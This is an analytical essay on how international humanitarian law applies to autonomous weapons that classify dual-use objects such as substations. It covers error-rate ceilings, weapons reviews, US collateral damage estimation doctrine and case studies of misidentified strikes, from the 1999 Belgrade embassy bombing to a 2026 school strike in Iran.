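| How testers find the truth | See whether the mine still works | Measure the distance | Find out who was using the object |

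A universal ceiling on errors is much harder to justify for judgments about how an object is used than for mine failures. A factory can test a batch of mines and expect similar ones to fail at about the same rate elsewhere, but a classifier that works well in one country may rely on clues that mean something else in another. The enemy can also change the classifier's error rate by moving its equipment or copying civilian arrangements.

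*Amended Protocol II* treats the two kinds of error differently. It sets percentages for mines that fail to switch off, but none for cases of doubt about whether a house or school is in military use. For those cases, it repeats the presumption of civilian use from Additional Protocol I.

The appeal judges' reasoning in *Gotovina* applies to autonomous targeting better than the margin they rejected. Anyone who relies on an error rate should be able to show that it comes from evidence of how the weapon performs in conditions similar to those where it will be used. A government that certified a classifier as 95% accurate in one region and assumed the same figure everywhere would repeat the trial chamber's mistake of applying one margin to all four towns.

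### Thresholds of risk

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, proposes setting thresholds through a common procedure instead of a single number. The procedure adapts a method that the UN's climate panel uses to assess risk. It covers the hazard, the people and objects exposed to it (such as power plants and bridges), how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist.

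The assessors then place each risk in a grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, each band 20 percentage points wide. In the illustrative version, a serious harm is a negligible risk if its likelihood is below 20%, a high risk between 20% and 40%, and an extreme risk above 60%. If the information behind an estimate is weak, the assessors can move the likelihood up one band. The risk from a classifier that nobody had tested in the relevant country could then rise from negligible to high without any change in the classifier's estimated error rate.

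The bands are too wide for choosing between classifiers. A system that is correct for 84% of the substations it flags falls in the same band as one that is correct for 99%. If hitting a civilian substation counts as a serious harm, both risks would be negligible on the grid. Blanchard and colleagues call the grid an initial framework and suggest continuous scales as one improvement.

The rating also depends on whether the likelihood refers to one strike or a whole mission. A weapon with a 1% chance of error per strike has an almost 40% chance of at least one error in 50 independent strikes. Using the mission figure would raise the rating for the same serious harm from negligible to high.

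To decide how much risk is tolerable, Blanchard and colleagues suggest a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

weight = (Wx × Ix) / (Wy × Cy)

Ix is how severely the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and Cy is how important it is to satisfy a competing interest such as national security. Wx and Wy are the abstract weights the community gives to the principle and the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle and so means a lower tolerance for risk. The formula has the same problem as other attempts to balance gain against harm, which is that an attacker may not legally trade distinction for military advantage.

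Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers on the legal principles because states have not agreed on risk levels and any figures could seem arbitrary. They want a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to set the tolerances. They acknowledge that it would be hard to decide who belongs to the global community that the forum would represent.

### Testing and weapons reviews

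States could apply a ceiling in their national weapons reviews without waiting for such a forum. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not set a testing method or a maximum error rate, and Blanchard and colleagues note doubts about whether it is suitable for enforcing a risk threshold.

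The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, sets its own policy in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask the operator for further input. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it does not specify them.

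Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, intended targets, environment or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Requiring reapproval is sensible for dual-use objects, because a weapon tested on tanks would need a new review before it searched for substations. A move from the front to a rear area could also require one, since the base rate may be far lower there. The reviews apply only to weapons that the Pentagon counts as autonomous, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes disagreement over what that term means.

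Showing that a weapon meets a strict ceiling takes many tests. Testers need roughly 300 civilian substations in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%, because a classifier with a 1% rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. For 0.27%, the rate at which 95% of targets in the invented region would be lawful, they need about 1,100. That is more civilian substations than the region contains, and 1,100 pictures of the same few sites would not be an adequate substitute, so testers would have to use sites elsewhere, where the clues might differ. They would also need to know the true use of every site.

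### How a good average can hide doubtful strikes

The main legal objection to a ceiling follows from Sari's reading of the duty to verify. If the duty applies to each object, a low error rate across all strikes cannot excuse an attack on an object whose status was plainly doubtful.

Suppose a system flags 100 substations and 95 of them are military objectives, which exactly meets a 95% requirement. It flagged 90 because they stand inside guarded barracks or have a military cable running from them. The other 10 are in ordinary neighbourhoods, and it flagged them because army lorries were parked nearby.

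| Reason for the flag | Substations flagged | Military objectives | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside barracks or connected to a military cable | 90 | 89 | 99% |
| Army lorries parked nearby | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All flagged substations | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Four of the five mistakes are among the ten neighbourhood substations. An officer who looked at one of these and knew how the system had performed on similar sites would have a 60% chance of being right. That passes Norway's test of "more likely than not" but hardly amounts to reasonable certainty. The system's better record on the other 90 would not strengthen the evidence about this substation.

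A manufacturer could even raise the average without making the weapon any better at judging substations. If the same weapon also attacked 100 tanks and identified all of them correctly, 97.5% of its targets would be lawful, but four of the ten neighbourhood substations would still be civilian. Test reports should therefore separate results by type of object and, where possible, by kind of evidence.

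Defenders of a ceiling can reply that a tested error rate is evidence that a commander's belief is reasonable, not a substitute for forming one. Commanders already rely on past performance when they judge an informant or a sensor. If an informant has been right nine times out of ten, that is a reason to believe the next report, unless a drone has just shown that the building in question is empty. Likewise, when nothing else is known about a flagged substation, the classifier's error rate for similar substations may be the best available guide, but it no longer is when more specific information contradicts the classification.

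On this reading, a weapon whose error rate exceeds the ceiling may not be used, but a rate below it is not enough to justify a strike, because the commander must still consider any available information that distinguishes a particular object from others like it.

It is harder to say how finely the objects should be divided. Testers could split the 100 substations until each was its own group, but each judgment would then be either right or wrong, and there would be no useful error rate. The duty to verify suggests a practical limit, which is to separate only the groups that the attacker can, or feasibly could, distinguish before the strike. Parked lorries and military cables are visible in advance, so substations with each kind of evidence should have separate rates. A reviewer could then approve the weapon for substations inside barracks or with military cables and require it to refer the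 neighbourhood ones to an analyst, provided that it can reliably distinguish the kinds of evidence.

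## Whether collateral damage estimates allow for misclassification

Armies have a formal procedure for predicting civilian harm before a strike, called collateral damage estimation. The American method assumes that the target is a military objective and estimates how many civilians the attack will hurt. If the estimate also included the chance that the target itself is civilian, a commander could treat misclassification as one more source of expected harm.

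### Which edition is in force

The first edition of the US military's instruction on collateral damage estimation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), is public. The edition in force is edition E, dated 31 July 2024, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). Students need a SECRET clearance to take the course, and the text of edition E does not appear to be public. The newest public edition seems to be edition B, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015).

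The 2026 course still has a lesson on each of the five levels of analysis in the 2015 edition, so the method's outline is probably the same, though details may have changed. It has no lesson devoted to deciding whether a target is a military objective. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands teach the same material, as does NATO, so the method's assumptions matter well beyond the United States.

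### No-strike lists

Each regional US command keeps a no-strike list of places that its forces may not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort protected facilities into two categories. Category I is the more sensitive and includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, dams and nuclear power stations. Category II includes homes, markets and banks, along with the ordinary power stations and substations that supply civilians.

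A command must build its no-strike list from a core set of facility types, which includes waterworks and nuclear power stations. The command may add ordinary power stations and substations, but the core set does not include them. A substation's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it serves an army. Avoiding only the core types would not stop an autonomous weapon from striking ordinary substations.

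In the 2009 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff placed every facility of unknown function in Category II, a practice that resembled the rule of doubt. The 2015 tables have no such entry, although commands may still list unverified sites to protect them.

When a command decides that a listed site serves the enemy, staff add a second, "hostile" code or a dual-use remark to the site's database record. The command may strike the site while the code or remark remains. Normally only the regional commander or a delegate can change a site's status, but there are exceptions for troops under fire and for urgent strikes when intelligence confirms military use.

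The 2015 edition recommends reviewing these sites periodically but sets no schedule. If a site shows no sign of returning to its civilian function within 12 months, the command should have the site's no-strike record removed, although analysts keep the removed entry under review. An analyst's mistake could therefore stay in the database until someone found evidence against it, and after a year the record of the site's protected function might be gone.

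### Five questions and five levels

Before an attack, the method requires answers to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably injure or kill?
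5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

In 2009 the first question was "Can I PID [positively identify] the object I want to affect?" The Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded it in 2015 to reflect that identification is not primarily the estimating analyst's responsibility. The analyst confirms that someone else has identified the target and that it is a valid military target, and stops if either can't be confirmed.

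This division of labour is sensible, since a specialist in blast effects may know little about who uses a power grid. But the first question has only a yes-or-no answer, so once the identification is accepted, a target that is 60% likely to be military goes through the same calculation as one that is 99% likely. The estimate therefore omits the risk of misidentification, which causes most collateral damage incidents according to both public editions.

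The analyst then works through up to five levels.

| Level | What the analyst does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches a radius that covers almost any conventional US weapon | Under a 10% chance of a serious wound to someone standing in the open |
| 2 | Uses a smaller radius for guided weapons in general | Same |
| 3 | Chooses a particular warhead and fuze | Same |
| 4 | Usually sets the warhead to explode underground or inside the target | Under 1% structural damage to nearby buildings |
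| 5 | Estimates the number of casualties | In 2015, comparison with a casualty cut-off value |

At each of the first four levels, the analyst can generally stop with a "low" estimate if no protected object lies within the radius. Imagery of the area should be less than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. That may be recent enough to show a new house, but a substation can start or stop supplying the military in a day. When time is short, aircrew or forward observers may make a quicker verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a degraded form of the method.

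### How the method counts people at dual-use sites

All dual-use targets require a Level 5 estimate, even if nothing else stands nearby. The formula is:

casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for a dual-use target, but it can fall to 0.25 for a neighbouring building if only the outer half of the weapon's radius reaches that building.

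The 2015 edition added a way to calculate the percentage affected for large dual-use facilities. The analyst estimates, to the nearest 5%, how much of the facility lies within the weapon's Level 3 radius. The method uses the radius for a warhead that explodes on the surface or in the air, because it does not assume that walls will shield people inside the target from fragments.

In a hypothetical example, a dual-use factory has 40,000 square feet of floor space, of which 10,000 lie within the radius. The estimate is 30 casualties by day, when there are three people per 1,000 square feet, and two at night, when there are 0.2 per 1,000.

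Everyone inside a dual-use target counts as a civilian in a collateral damage estimate unless there is more specific intelligence about them. This offers some protection if analysts wrongly label a civilian factory dual-use, because the estimate still includes its 30 workers. But if they wrongly conclude that only the army uses the factory, they no longer classify it as dual-use, and the estimate leaves out the workers. The coalition made a similar mistake about the former boarding school near Raqqa.

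### The casualty cut-off value

Under the 2015 edition, the analyst compared the result with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value in the rules of engagement. With a cut-off of five, the factory would have received a "low" estimate, provided the attack took place at night. If the estimate exceeded the cut-off at every time of day, the Secretary of Defense or the President had to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that authority.

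Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel, told the trade publication Defense Daily how these limits originated. On 7 October 2001, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer blocked the strike because four people near Omar might be civilians. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, believed they were bodyguards but could not prove it. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance. Gersten said that with a limit of six, a commander who saw four people could have gone ahead.

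The limit thus allowed a commander to act without settling whether the bystanders were civilians. It did not address doubt about the target, and nobody in Gersten's account doubted that the man was Omar. The cut-off of 30 used in Iraq in 2003 let commanders accept up to 30 expected civilian casualties from a strike on a lawful target, but it did not permit strikes on the wrong buildings.

For most targets, the cut-off value was zero during much of the Obama administration. The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, with edition C of the instruction. A spokesman told Defense Daily this was because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought the values had at least forced commanders to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, saw strong evidence that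 lower values led to better outcomes for civilians.

Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, thought the values had served little purpose because the Pentagon did not check predicted deaths against actual ones. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA also wanted such checks, because predicted and actual deaths differed. Public sources do not show what threshold, if any, now requires a strike to be referred to a higher commander.

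### NATO's definition and Germany's objection

The Joint Chiefs define a dual-use site as a valid military target that also serves civilians, so the label already implies a decision about the site's status. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines it as a facility that serves both military and civilian purposes and that "may, or may not, be a valid military objective". Staff must apply the test of distinction first and then assess proportionality.

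Germany formally objected that this is legally incorrect. In its view, a dual-use facility is by definition a valid military objective, because it is civilian in nature but the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for a military purpose. Germany also criticized a note that discusses whether an object with no military purpose or use could be a valid military objective, arguing that such an object cannot be dual-use.

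Germany is right about the note, but its definition omits the requirement of a definite military advantage. NATO's wording, "may, or may not", allows for an object that has a military use but fails that requirement, such as the server whose images are also stored elsewhere.

The United States objected to a different NATO passage, on attacking sites on the no-strike list. Under that passage, a listed site can be attacked only if its protected function has ended, so a hospital that still treats patients keeps its protection even if it contains an enemy command post. The United States replied that dual-use objects lose their protected status even though they keep their protected function, since otherwise an enemy could shield a headquarters by placing it beside a protected function. Read literally, NATO's passage would rule out attacking any listed substation that still supplied homes.

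These differences could cause errors when allies share data. If one country's staff label a bridge "dual-use" before deciding its status, software built on the American definition might treat it as an already validated target.

### What the estimate leaves out when the target is civilian

Suppose intelligence officers report that a substation sends 12 megawatts to an air-defence headquarters and 8 to homes. Nobody works inside the substation, but an analyst expects that bombing it would injure or kill two people in a neighbouring house. If the report is wrong, all 20 megawatts go to homes.

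| | Substation serves the headquarters | Substation serves only civilians | Average if the report is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders harmed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian power lost | 8 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 10.4 megawatts |
| Military advantage | Full | None | 80% of full |

The casualty estimate is two in every column because the blast reaches the same house whoever uses the electricity. But if the substation serves only civilians, there is no military advantage to justify those casualties, and everyone harmed by the loss of power is a civilian. The attack has also destroyed a civilian object.

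Across 100 such attacks, the method would predict 200 casualties regardless of which system had picked the targets. If the system was right 84% of the time, 32 of those casualties would occur at substations with no military role, compared with 132 if it was right 34% of the time. Comparing predicted with actual casualties, as Lewis and Garlasco recommended, would test the blast model but would not reveal misclassified targets.

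Wood argues that a misclassified object can count as incidental damage. An army that accepted this would have to add the civilian substations it expected to hit, 16 in the first case and 66 in the second, to the harm it weighed, but the American worksheet has no line for them. Staff could instead give the commander a separate estimate for each possible status of the target, along with the probability of that status. This would show the commander the risk of misclassification, but it would not make a doubtful target lawful.

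Autonomous weapons create a further difficulty, because an analyst needs a known target to draw a radius around. For moving vehicles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts instead draw the radius around each protected object along the vehicle's likely route, and a strike outside those areas counts as "low". An army could program a tank-hunting weapon not to fire inside the same areas.

This would not work for substations, because losing the substation itself harms civilians and every dual-use site needs its own Level 5 estimate. Analysts who had prepared all those estimates could choose the targets themselves.

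### Whether the civilian part of a target counts

Even when a dual-use building is classified correctly, there is disagreement about whether damage to its civilian parts counts in the proportionality analysis. In 2021 Israel struck the Jalaa building in Gaza, which contained media offices. Israel held that Hamas's use of part of the building made all of it a military objective, so the civilian offices did not enter the analysis. Lattimer notes in the Lieber Institute article that some other armed forces take this approach but the ICRC does not.

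Israel's position can be defended using the binary test. If the whole building is a single military object, damage to it is not damage to a civilian object. The ICRC's position can be defended on the ground that the tenants of a civilian office lose as much as they would if the office were in a separate building next door. In a twelve-storey building with an armed group on one floor, Israel's approach leaves damage to the 11 civilian floors out of the proportionality assessment.

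The ICRC's approach also limits the effect of some mistakes. If an attacker wrongly believes that an armed group uses one floor, the attacker must still count the loss of the other 11 as civilian damage, and that loss may be enough to prevent the strike. Under Israel's approach, the same mistake removes protection from the whole building, and the attacker does not count the loss of its civilian offices when assessing proportionality.

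Civilians inside the building remain civilians on either view. The American worksheet counts them but does not value property. If everyone has left, the casualty estimate for the building is zero on either view, and the commander has to consider the loss of the offices separately. How parts are treated can also depend on where staff draw the target's outline. A clinic inside a barracks gets its own entry on the no-strike list, so analysts treat it as a protected object near the target.

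Commanders take a legal risk if they leave civilian damage out of the proportionality assessment. Lattimer cites the case of General Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in that case that apparently disproportionate attacks can support an inference that civilians were the real target. When a strike will extensively damage infrastructure that serves civilians, failing to justify the damage as collateral makes such a finding more likely.

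### Later effects of lost power and water

Damage to a power station is different from the harm people suffer when its electricity stops. A commander who left the station's civilian part out of the proportionality assessment could still count patients who die in a hospital across town, since they are not part of the target. A power cut counts most clearly under the proportionality rule when it leads to death, injury or damage to civilian objects, for example when a water pump stops and people fall ill.

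NATO's doctrine describes targeting as a process that considers "direct and indirect reasonably foreseeable effects". The American worksheet has space for casualties from toxic plumes, contamination and floods, but none for casualties from lost power or water. Level 1 includes a question about whether an attack would severely affect civilian health. A long power cut could qualify, but the examples given are floods, uncontrollable fires and releases of toxic or radioactive material. If a bomb threatens a civilian power line and the analyst cannot prevent that, the estimate is still "low" unless something else is at risk.

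The Joint Chiefs of Staff are more cautious about cyber operations. In a separate appendix to the instruction, they warn that networks shared by soldiers and civilians create a risk of "cascading collateral effects", and call for intelligence on second-order and later effects. In 2015 they had no joint method for estimating such effects. The same reasoning applies to bombs, because a hospital that loses power faces the same danger whether malware or an explosion disabled the substation.

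A rough estimate is often possible. Suppose the substation in the earlier example also supplies a hospital where 20 patients depend on machines, and the hospital's generator has a 10% chance of failing. If all 20 would die without power, the expected number of additional deaths is two, which raises the casualty estimate from two to four. The new estimate is still the same whether or not the substation serves the headquarters. Including the hospital deaths makes the proportionality assessment more complete but does not correct a mistake about the target's status.

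Strikes on a grid also have to be assessed together. Destroying one substation may cause little harm if others can carry its load, but destroying a fifth substation may leave a district without heat. An autonomous weapon that assessed each one as if the rest of the grid were intact would underestimate the harm from later strikes. Lattimer describes how repeated Russian attacks on energy infrastructure left large parts of Kyiv without light or heat for weeks in sub-zero temperatures.

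The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officials over strikes on Ukraine's electrical infrastructure. The alleged crimes are directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm. Together, these charges cover a strike on a power station whether the station was a civilian object or a military objective.

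## How often human-directed strikes have misjudged dual-use sites

Holding machines to the standard of human performance requires knowing how often people strike the wrong site, but no army publishes that figure. Researchers have mostly studied incidents in which civilians died, and these studies reveal more about why people make mistakes than how often.

### What the casualty studies count

The largest review covers more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) describes the review's findings in discussing international forces in Afghanistan and the coalition against ISIS, which carried out legal and policy reviews of every strike. In some incidents, commanders had knowingly accepted the civilian harm for a military gain. In the vast majority, people had mistakenly missed signs that civilians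 were present or taken civilians for fighters. Often they had linked intelligence to the wrong person or place, or seen hostile intent in innocent behaviour.

The review counts both misidentifying a target and misjudging collateral damage as human error. An officer who correctly identifies a weapons store but overlooks the family next door has made only the second mistake.

For a *New York Times* investigation published in December 2021, the journalist Azmat Khan, who later co-wrote the *Yale Law Journal* article on dual-use objects, obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. The newspaper found that misidentification caused 17% of incidents but nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. On average, a misidentification therefore killed or injured more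 than twice as many civilians as an incident with another cause. One likely explanation is that planners who believe a building holds only fighters have no reason to choose a smaller bomb or wait until the building is empty.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call misidentification the cause of most collateral damage incidents, which suggests a share well above the 17%. The two sources probably define misidentification differently. Both shares count only incidents that went wrong, so neither shows what percentage of all strikes hit a civilian object by mistake.

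Turning the newspaper's figure into a rate per strike requires dividing by all strikes, including those that harmed nobody. The coalition reported about 29,000 strikes between August 2014 and January 2018. If 17% of the 216 accepted incidents were misidentifications, there were about 37, or roughly one for every 800 strikes.

For a 2017 article, *The Uncounted*, Khan and another journalist, Anand Gopal, visited the sites of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq, whether or not anyone had complained about them. As Haque recounts in Just Security, they found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they could find no ISIS target nearby. That suggests roughly one strike in ten killed civilians where there was no military target.

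| Basis of the estimate | Apparent misidentifications | Strikes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents the Pentagon accepted | About 37 | About 29,000 | 0.13% |
| Visits to strike sites | About 10 | Just over 100 | About 10% |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 80. The first is almost certainly too low, because the Pentagon counts a mistake only if civilians were killed or injured, someone reported it and the military accepted the report. A bomb that destroyed an empty civilian warehouse would normally stay in the records as a successful strike. If the coalition overlooked misidentifications as often as it overlooked civilian deaths, the actual rate would be 31 times as high, or about 4%.

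The second estimate may not represent the whole campaign, because the journalists worked in three areas that ISIS had held. It may be too high, since ISIS could have used a building without leaving any trace that a visitor would find months later. It also omits strikes on civilian objects that killed nobody, which would make it too low. Even if the strikes were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

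Neither estimate separates dual-use sites from houses and vehicles. Both give only the share of strikes that were correct, because nobody recorded how many civilian buildings the analysts examined and rightly left alone. The human false positive rate for dual-use objects is therefore unknown, and without it no one can predict how the same analysts would perform where military objectives were rarer. The Pentagon has measured how accurately analysts recognise objects, which Air Force Times reports as 84%, but that figure does not measure how well they judge who is using a building.

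### Strikes on the wrong building

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 15 other people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building housed the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that traded in arms. The directorate's real headquarters was a few hundred metres away.

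George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that three things had gone wrong. Officers had the directorate's street address and estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets, a method unsuited to aiming bombs. The databases that should have prevented the attack did not show where China had moved the embassy in 1996. No one who reviewed the target noticed either mistake. The reviews relied on the same faulty databases, so they were not independent checks.

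The committee that examined the bombing campaign for the war crimes prosecutor concluded that the aircrew was not criminally responsible, because others had given them the wrong target, and it saw no basis for charging senior leaders. The CIA dismissed one officer. The United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage to its embassy and $4.5 million to the victims, but China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

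An American gunship made a similar error in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had captured. According to the US military's investigation, the coordinates led the aircraft's sensors to an open field, so the crew searched nearby for a large building that matched the verbal description. They found a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières and fired on it, killing 42 people.

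Devitt and colleagues note that the hospital had reported its location and was on the no-strike list, and that infrared sensors may not show a coloured emblem such as a red cross. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list. The investigation found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people but said that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

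The crew in Kunduz had a short description of a type of building and attacked the nearest one that fitted, which is roughly what an autonomous weapon does with a target profile. The Saudi-led coalition's strikes on hospitals in Yemen resemble Kunduz, since Devitt and colleagues report that most of them were on targets that came up at short notice. Time pressure evidently makes mistakes more likely. But the people who chose the target in Belgrade had weeks to check it, and their mistake shows that more time does not help if every check uses the same wrong data.

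### Misjudged and disputed uses

Two laser-guided bombs hit the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad early on 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraq counted more than 400 dead, nearly all of them civilians who had gone there to escape the bombing. American planners believed the Iraqi military had turned the shelter into a command centre. In its report to Congress, the Pentagon said the site had barbed wire around it, camouflage on the roof and armed guards at the doors, and that the coalition did not know civilians were inside.

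These observations may all have been accurate, but a government could also put a fence and guards around a civilian air-raid shelter. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the United States knew the building had served as a civilian shelter during Iraq's war with Iran. It argued that the coalition should have warned, before attacking, that it no longer considered the building a civilian shelter. No international court has ruled on the strike. As with the building near Raqqa, whether the coalition misclassified the bunker depends on whether it also contained a working command post, as American officials maintained.

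On 20 August 1998, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles in response to al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in East Africa. The main evidence against the factory was soil that a CIA source had collected nearby. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a substance used to make the nerve agent VX. American officials also believed that Osama bin Laden had a financial interest in the factory.

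The factory was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicine, producing about half of the country's medicines by some estimates, though officials first said that it made no ordinary medicines. They also had not known that Salah Idris, a Saudi-based businessman, had bought it a few months earlier. Tests that Idris commissioned found no trace of the chemical. The attack reportedly killed a watchman, but nobody has reliably counted the people who died because medicine ran short.

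The United States bombed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, alleging that it was linked to chemical weapons production. It never withdrew the allegation, and no court has tested it. An American appeals court dismissed the owner's claims in 2010 because it considered the decision to strike a political question for the president and Congress. A list of past errors would therefore need a rule for classifying this strike. The published evidence of weapons production is weak, so counting the strike as a success because nobody has disproved the allegation would contradict the legal rule that normally civilian objects are presumed civilian in case of doubt. But misclassification is less clearly established here than in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the maps used for targeting were wrong.

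### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, occupied a building that was once part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school's walls were blue and pink, and satellite images also showed that the watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt.

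An American cruise missile struck the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor had counted 156 dead. People briefed on the preliminary American inquiry told the Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military target when it passed its data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

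A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) added that the school might still have had ties to the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Such ties would not have made it a military objective, because a classroom of six-year-olds makes no effective contribution to military action, regardless of who pays the teachers.

Pentagon investigators also found that at least one American analyst had noticed the site's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The American press reported this in September 2026, and the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV summarised the reports in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The correct information existed for about seven years without reaching the people who planned the strike.

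The investigators also blamed excessive reliance on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support tool made by the American company Palantir. In Iran it combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CCTV's summary says that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

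Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to doubt the target. The accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The false label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and nothing in the accounts shows that a classifier mistook a playground for a naval facility. The software seems to have mattered because some officers assumed it was making a check that nobody had assigned to it. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also lists the military's cuts to staff who worked on preventing civilian harm as a reported cause.

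American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, an average of one every minute and a half, and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. If only 1% of the month's strikes had hit misclassified objects, that would have been 130 strikes. The pace left little time for checking, but it is a weak excuse for failing to check the school against recent images, because the school was not going to move and the attackers chose when to start the war.

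By 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that an initial military inquiry had concluded by early March that American forces were probably responsible. In May, the head of Central Command said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an incident. Without that review, the military itself may not learn why its targeting data were wrong.

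The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that US forces had deliberately aimed at the building, rejecting the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission based this finding on a reckless failure to verify the target. The mission classed a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd the same day as a disproportionate attack that resulted from the choice of a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area.

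Lawyers disagree about the war crime finding. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case, and Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's reasoning. One difficulty is that Additional Protocol I makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm, and an officer who sincerely believes that a school is a naval building lacks that knowledge. But the United States could have broken its duty to verify the target even if no individual committed a crime. The playground was visible on commercial satellite images by 2018, so it is hard to argue that checking was infeasible.

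### When the facts were clear and the law was not

In other well-known cases, the attackers knew what the target was and what it did, but people disagreed about whether that made it a military objective. Counting these cases as human errors would confuse legal disagreements, which better sensors would not have resolved, with intelligence failures.

NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade on 23 April 1999, killing 16 employees. NATO said the station was part of the military's communications network and also spread propaganda. The committee that reviewed the campaign considered the attack acceptable insofar as it was meant to disrupt military communications, but found the legal basis "more debatable" if the aim was to stop propaganda. The station was back on the air within hours, so the attack may not have offered a definite military advantage. The committee recommended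 no investigation. In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case brought by victims' relatives because it considered the bombing outside its jurisdiction.

The 1991 attack on Iraq's electricity system was much broader. A study commissioned by the US Air Force found that the coalition had put almost 88% of Iraq's generating capacity out of action. The system supplied air defences and weapons factories, but also water pumps, sewage plants and hospitals. Planners told the *Washington Post* later that year that they had also wanted leverage over Iraq after the war. Political leverage of this kind does not meet the definition as a reason for selecting a target. But a particular power station might have met it because it supplied military users, whatever else the planners wanted.

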